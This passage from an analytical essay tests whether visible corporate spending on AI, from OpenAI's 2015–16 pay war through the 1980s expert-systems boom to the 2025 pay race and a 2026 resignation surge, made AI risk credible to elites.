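Google had amassed researchers, and OpenAI's founders responded by trying to hire them. Musk wrote that the "whole point" of the announcement was to attract top talent. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind planned "massive counteroffers" to everyone who was joining. He wrote that DeepMind's people were "literally cornering" his recruits at NIPS, the conference where Hinton had auctioned his company three years earlier. Altman proposed raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day, OpenAI added $100,000 to each salary and asked its staff to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

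In February 2016 Brockman wrote to Musk about pay. His email gives a clearer picture of researchers' earnings than the comparisons with football players that circulated in 2014:

| Employer | Person | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Founding team | $275,000, plus Y Combinator shares |
| OpenAI | New employees | $175,000, plus a bonus of about $125,000 |
| DeepMind | A founding member of OpenAI (offer) | $250,000 in total |
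| Apple | Various researchers (offers) | $550,000, probably plus shares |
| Google | Ian Goodfellow | $165,000, plus $600,000 in shares |
| Facebook | Andrew Tulloch | $800,000, much of it in shares |
| Facebook | A founding member of OpenAI (spoken offer) | About $1.25 million |

Brockman was asking how much to offer, so he had some reason to pick high examples, but the sums still vary widely. DeepMind, whose purchase had made the market famous, offered one of the lowest.

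These figures also show how much pay some of OpenAI's researchers gave up. In Spence's terms, a pay cut of several hundred thousand dollars is a more informative signal than a company's purchase, because it is expensive for anyone who doesn't care about the project. But it doesn't show why they joined, which might have been to make AI safe, to publish freely or to work with Sutskever. According to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, Brockman testified that the non-profit mission gave OpenAI the "moral high ground" over competitors such as DeepMind. That would have appealed to researchers with any of these motives.

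Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. OpenAI announced the $1 billion. The non-profit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024).

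Musk evidently believed that people judged an AI laboratory by its budget. This is good evidence that a shrewd participant expected visible spending to create credibility, which is half of the spending explanation. But he wanted OpenAI to be credible as an employer and a rival to Google, and did not suggest that $1 billion would convince anyone that AI was dangerous. Headline sums can also mislead, since donors had given less than a sixth of the $1 billion by the time OpenAI turned to investors.

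OpenAI's arrival raised the cost of hiring researchers for every lab, including OpenAI. In February 2016 Altman told Musk that he would need more money than he had budgeted, partly because of "the salaries in the field". They settled on $35 million a year for three years, with $20 million of it from Musk. OpenAI's tax return for 2016 lists 52 employees, about as many as DeepMind had when Google bought it.

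### One laboratory or several

In January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk that the founders' remedy, making AI open source so that anyone could use and change it, was no "panacea" for the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to an essay on what happens if AI improves very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Sutskever summarised the argument for his colleagues: if unsafe AI is easier to build than safe AI, sharing the science helps an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe kind first.

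Sutskever largely conceded the point. He replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right for now, at least "for recruitment purposes", so openness was partly a way to compete for staff.

Brockman argued for having several laboratories in March 2016, when a magazine asked him about OpenAI's approach. If many agents have about the same capabilities, he wrote, they can keep any one bad actor in check. This works if AI improves gradually, so that nobody gets far ahead. If it improves very suddenly, the others may be unable to restrain the first laboratory to succeed, and having more laboratories mainly makes each of them hurry. Hassabis's plan for a single team avoided that hurry, but everyone else would have to trust the team and its owner. Hassabis led that team, and Musk had lost the chance to own it, so each favoured the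 arrangement that suited him.

Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, testified about how competition affects safety. He said that the economic value of AGI gives companies an enormous incentive to be first, and that "each company feels that it needs to be in this race". He accepted that Musk would face the same incentives if Tesla were developing AGI. The argument also applies to OpenAI, whose founders joined the race in 2015 because they were afraid of who might win it.

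### The warning to President Obama

Musk also testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). The warning had little effect, which Musk explained by saying that at the time "AI was not good enough to seem scary smart" (Wang, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

If he is right, this counts against the view that spending alone persuaded officials. Google's purchase of DeepMind had been public for at least eleven months, and the president could have asked almost anyone in the industry what it meant. He would have needed to see a program that alarmed him, and no program in 2015 would have alarmed a layman.

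There is little evidence for this meeting's purpose. Savitt asked Musk in court whether anyone else had ever said it was about AI safety. Musk was also guessing at Obama's reasons, and a president might accept that a danger is real but see nothing useful to do about it in his last two years in office. Hindsight may also have affected Musk's answer, because by 2026 the systems of 2015 looked primitive. They had still been good enough to frighten Musk, who had invested in DeepMind and knew the people building them.

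## Other booms and earlier warnings as tests

Letters and testimony cannot show what Musk, Altman or a president would have believed if Google had never bought DeepMind, but other periods offer a rough test. If visible spending makes AI risk credible to elites, alarm should be low before companies and governments spend heavily on AI and rise when they do.

### The boom in expert systems

In the early 1980s companies rushed to build expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote rules, tested them on sample cases and went back to the specialist when the program made a mistake. The showpiece was XCON, which began with 480 rules and turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers into instructions for the factory. Digital boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million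 a year, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) cites the usual estimates that investment reached about $1 billion in 1985 alone, which is more than any reported price for DeepMind, even before inflation. Russell and Norvig's textbook describes an AI industry that grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, though this total includes robots, vision systems and special hardware. A participant recalls in *AI memories* that the expert-systems business never became very large but attracted "undue attention". The attention matters more than the revenue here, because the spending explanation is about what outsiders noticed.

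Employers also competed for AI talent in the 1980s. By 1984 anyone who could claim a few months of AI experience could find a lucrative job, and one founder remembered about one new expert-systems company appearing each week. Senator sees in articles from the time the idea that AI scientists were so scarce that they could choose among sponsors.

Governments joined in after Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Japan spent $400 million on it, according to a 1992 New York Times story reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who co-founded three AI companies, campaigned to persuade Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. American companies formed a research consortium in response. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA,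 spent just over $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme, according to Times Higher Education's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004). The European Commission set up the ESPRIT programme and Britain set up the Alvey programme, according to the *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*.

Officials who could not have judged Japan's choice of programming language could still see how much money Japan had committed, and this persuaded them that AI mattered to national wealth and defence. Japan's choice was a poor guide, since by 1992 its own computer industry did not want the technology.

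If spending also made the danger credible, some of these officials and executives should have begun to fear losing control of machines, but there is little sign that they did. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of the field and concluded that the hype was mainly about useful, narrow programs. In a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, he found only three made between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems. Contractors working with MIRI assembled the collection and may have missed some forecasts, but if the boom had convinced people that human-level AI was near, the collection should still contain more than three from those years.

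The business press considered the idea and dropped it. A 1982 Fortune article that Muehlhauser quotes opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution and asking whether researchers were "on the threshold of a breakthrough", but the rest described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Two years later the same writer called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, but thought they had no better claim to intelligence than many ordinary programs.

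The disaster researchers feared was a collapse in funding. At a 1984 panel, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a "deep unease" about inflated expectations. He imagined every start-up failing and everybody hurriedly renaming their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". Some people already called this an "AI Winter". In the New York Times articles that Fast and Horvitz studied, complaints about lack of progress peaked in 1988, long before mentions of losing control of AI became more common.

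### What the 1980s lacked

The idea of losing control of machines already existed by the 1980s, so people could have feared it then. In June 1972 ten men, most of them AI researchers, met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss the social effects of their work. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructs the meeting from archives. The participants listed "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems" among the risks, along with help for "political megalomaniacs" and cut-throat international competition in AI. The organiser, Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, asked them in a questionnaire about the risk of an ultimate "take-over".

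Michie also put the takeover question to 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, while most of the others called it substantial and a few overwhelming, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. Nearly half of those who answered saw a serious danger a decade before the boom, though they may have thought it far off, since 42% of respondents expected human-level machines to take more than 50 years.

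Investment in the 1980s could therefore have made an existing claim about AI risk credible, and the claim had some expert support. I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines had been in print since the 1960s. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Pamela McCorduck reported in her 1979 book *Machines Who Think* the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's views on how hard it would be to align the goals of superior machines with human goals.

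But almost nobody worked to spread these ideas. The Lake Como group signed a conclusion that asked for no action. Michie then requested £4,000 for a two-year study and tried to hold another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find enough money or participants. The first organisation in the *Timeline of AI safety* dates from 2000. Hans Moravec, who made two of the three forecasts from the boom years, welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children".

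The best-known critics had related but different concerns. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that computer systems were already growing beyond human comprehension. He debated Michie on television in 1984, and a columnist who watched thought Weizenbaum looked defeated, according to *GOOD DATA GOING BAD*. *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* collects Jacky's articles from 1985 to 1987, in which he warned that unreliable software would undermine missile defence. Bostrom later feared instead that programs would succeed at the wrong task.

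Expert systems also gave people less to fear, because they could not learn and people had written every rule in them. No buyer paid a widely publicized price for a few scientists who said they wanted to build general AI. A defender of the spending explanation can reasonably say that the 1980s had heavy spending, but not the kind the explanation requires.

Feigenbaum's campaign suggests that the kind of advocate matters. He told Americans that Japan's spending was an economic threat, and they responded with industrial policy. In 2014 the people with a prepared argument about AI included Bostrom, Russell and MIRI, whose argument was about controlling it. Spending may draw attention to a technology, while people who already have an argument about it influence what the public worries about. If so, the 1980s show that spending alone is not enough to cause alarm about AI risk, but not that spending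 had no effect in 2014.

### Warnings before the prices

The opposite test is to look for concern before 26 January 2014, when outsiders could first have heard about a high price. If the spending explanation is right, elites should have shown little concern before then, and any concern should have come from people with another source of information.

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the investor Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. The *Timeline of AI safety* puts its launch in 2013, but either date is early enough. Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, was one of Britain's most established scientists. Tallinn fits the prediction because he had invested in DeepMind and funded earlier work on AI risk, but Price and Rees fit it less well. However, the centre also studied dangers other than AI, so Rees's support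 does not prove that he thought transformative AI was close.

In August 2013 Russell took part in a panel on the risks of advanced AI at IJCAI, one of the field's main international conferences. Google had bought Hinton's company by then, but nobody outside the auction knew the price. Since 1994 Russell had been asking what would happen if AI succeeded, and as a textbook author he could judge the field's progress without seeing a company's accounts.

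The number of new organisations did not jump after the DeepMind sale either. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists two launches in 2013, the Cambridge centre and the Foundational Research Institute, and two in 2014, the Future of Life Institute and AI Impacts. These numbers are small, and a launch usually takes months to prepare, so any effect of the sale might not have appeared until later. But they are what one would expect if concern had already been growing for other reasons.

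These cases show that some influential people became concerned about AI risk without news of corporate spending. They are weaker evidence about why the audience for such warnings later grew. Russell spoke to fellow specialists in 2013 and got little notice. In 2014 he signed an article with Hawking, and newspapers around the world reported the danger. DeepMind's purchase price had been reported in between, but Russell also had a much more famous co-author, so either could explain the added attention.

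### The researchers whom companies hired

Most of the people in the middle of the race played the danger down, which is some evidence against the idea that the race itself was alarming. Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun and Bengio thought human-level machines were far off, and Hinton was not yet alarmed. Many deep-learning researchers also dismissed Russell's warnings because they associated him with an older style of AI.

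This counts more against the view that a technical result caused the alarm than against the view that spending did. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio understood the ImageNet result as well as anyone, so if it had shown that dangerous machines were coming, they should have been among the first to say so. The spending explanation doesn't imply that they would have spoken early, because they could judge the research without seeing what companies would pay for it.

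Their doubts still cause a difficulty for it. An outsider who trusted Google's or Facebook's judgement enough to learn from what they paid should also have listened to the scientists they were paying. Take the illustrative outsider who gives transformative AI within decades a 10% chance, and for whom a heavy bid is 1.5 times likelier if the claim is true. Suppose that a hired scientist is half as likely to call such AI remote if it is really coming. After hearing both, the outsider's odds are

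$$\frac{1}{9} \times 1.5 \times 0.5 = \frac{1}{12}$$

or a probability of about 8%, which is lower than before the purchase. If the outsider suspects that company scientists would say something reassuring in any case, and uses 0.8 instead of 0.5, the result is about 12%. Either way, the price and the scientist together should have left the outsider roughly where they started.

Many outsiders probably heard only about the price. AFP's wire report on DeepMind gave the sum and quoted no sceptic, whereas LeCun explained his doubts in an interview for data specialists. The spending explanation can still hold despite the researchers' scepticism, but only for people who did not hear them or who discounted what they said. There were reasons to discount it, since deep learning had only just emerged from decades of neglect and its leaders had little wish to hear that their success might be a catastrophe.

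The researchers' opinions also changed very little when the money arrived. Legg took the danger seriously before and after Google bought DeepMind, and LeCun still doubted that human-level AI was near after he joined Facebook. Hinton became alarmed only in 2023, ten years after he sold his company. Bengio, who never took a full-time company job, became alarmed the same year. These are only four people, but one can compare their views before and after the money arrived, which is impossible for most of the executives and donors.

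### The pay race of 2025

In the summer of 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, started a second talent race, with much higher pay than the first. It hired the engineer who had led Apple's AI models team on a multiyear contract reportedly worth $200 million, and Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*. The reported value of the engineer's contract was half the first reported price for all of DeepMind. Zuckerberg said many of the published numbers were inaccurate but did not deny that the best people commanded a premium.

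Pay packages reached $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Andrew Tulloch, whose $800,000 a year at Facebook had worried Brockman in 2016, turned down an offer that reportedly included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, but joined Meta a few months later.

Meta's hiring should have been a better test of the spending explanation than the hiring in 2014. The sums per person were far larger, and Meta made its aim public by naming its new team after superintelligence. In 2014, readers had to infer that Google might be paying for more than better search results.

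The coverage nevertheless resembled that of 2014. The Philadelphia Inquirer compared the recruits to star athletes and described superintelligence as machines that people hope will outperform humans at every task. It examined the recruits' universities, their nationalities and the risk that Meta's existing staff would feel undervalued, but did not mention any danger from the machines. Avi Goldfarb, a professor at Toronto's business school, explained the pay without assuming that superintelligence was near. Meta had made $62.4 billion in profit in 2024, so $100 million would be a bargain for anyone who could raise that by 10%, or over $6 billion a year.

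Whether elites became more worried is harder to establish. A good test would need a survey that asked executives, officials and donors the same question about losing control of AI in, say, May and September 2025. Without one, the best available sign is how people reacted to warnings. The prominent resignations and statements over safety in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) date from 2023, 2024 and 2026, with none in the months after Meta's hiring spree. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to products, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million.

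If the pay race had made the public more receptive, the later warning would probably have drawn more attention than Leike's. It drew less, but that doesn't prove that interest had fallen, because Leike was better known and had left a company whose boardroom quarrels were already in the news. A rise in concern during the autumn of 2025 would also be hard to attribute to the pay race, because Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September.

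Even a clear finding that concern stayed flat would be weak evidence about 2014. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT and could judge for themselves what AI could do, so they had less need to judge the technology by its price. Most elites had also heard the arguments about AI risk by then, so a headline about pay could hardly introduce them to the subject in the way the DeepMind sale may have introduced Google's finance chief to it.

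### The surge of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). His post passed 100 million views within days, about 16 times as many as Leike's and 100 times as many as Sharma's.

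View counts measure attention rather than belief, but politicians also responded. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister asked for a treaty on superintelligence. The Democratic-aligned senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

Coxon complained about a race, but he offered readers the word of someone who had helped to train the models. His former colleagues then backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. By 2026, then, the warnings came from the companies' staff. In 2014 the most famous people inside the companies had been reassuring, and readers who wanted an alarming opinion had to go to Hawking, Musk or an old interview with Legg.

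Hinton's case is a reason for caution about concluding that testimony from insiders persuades people and spending does not. Hinton was far more eminent than Coxon when he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. His warning became a reference point for years, but Lichtenberg judges that it did not have the same effect, so the surge must have had some further cause.

Lichtenberg suggests the backlash against data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI companies use. Public opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year.

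Data centres are the most visible form of corporate spending, so spending may have contributed to the surge after all, but the mechanism would be quite different from the one in the spending explanation. Voters who resent rising electricity bills don't infer from them when machines will surpass people, but they may be more willing to believe the worst about the company responsible.

Chance is another possibility. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so each repetition encourages the next. It can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and it can start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts happened to share a post in its first hour.

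### Why the cases cannot isolate one cause

The periods differ in several ways at once:

| Period | Large sums in the news | Organised advocates | Prominent warnings from inside laboratories | Concern among elites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | Yes | No | Few | Little sign of it |
| 2012–2013 | No, prices still secret | Yes | Few | Some individuals |
| 2014–2015 | Yes | Yes | Few | Rose sharply |
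| Mid-2025 | Yes, much larger | Yes | Yes | No clear rise linked to the pay |
| September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with public support from colleagues | Rose sharply |

Isolating the effect of spending would require two periods that differed only in how much companies visibly spent. The table has no such pair. The closest is 2013 and 2014, but over those two years DeepMind published its Atari paper, Google agreed to an ethics board, Musk lost his bid and Bostrom published his book.

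The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of cases. With $k$ conditions that are each either present or absent, there are $2^k$ combinations, so the three conditions in the table give eight. Adding three more (a program that impresses ordinary people, a famous speaker and public anger at technology companies) would give 64, but there are only five historical periods to compare.

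Many explanations therefore fit equally well, and with so few cases, a small amendment can rescue almost any theory. One theory is that concern rises only when organised advocates and large sums are both present. This accounts for the first three rows of the table, but so does the theory that it takes advocates and a celebrity, because Hawking and Musk spoke out in 2014 and nobody comparable had done so in the 1980s. Mid-2025 counts against the first theory, unless one adds that a price can surprise people only once. Coxon counts against the second, unless one adds that by 2026 social media could make anyone famous in a day.

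The periods are also not independent of one another. LeCun's caution in 2014 came partly from remembering how earlier enthusiasm for AI had ended. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI in response to Google's purchases, and OpenAI was one of the two companies that Coxon accused eleven years later. The measurements also differ, ranging from newspaper paragraphs for the 1980s to signatures for 2015 and views for 2026, so "rose sharply" does not mean the same thing in each row.
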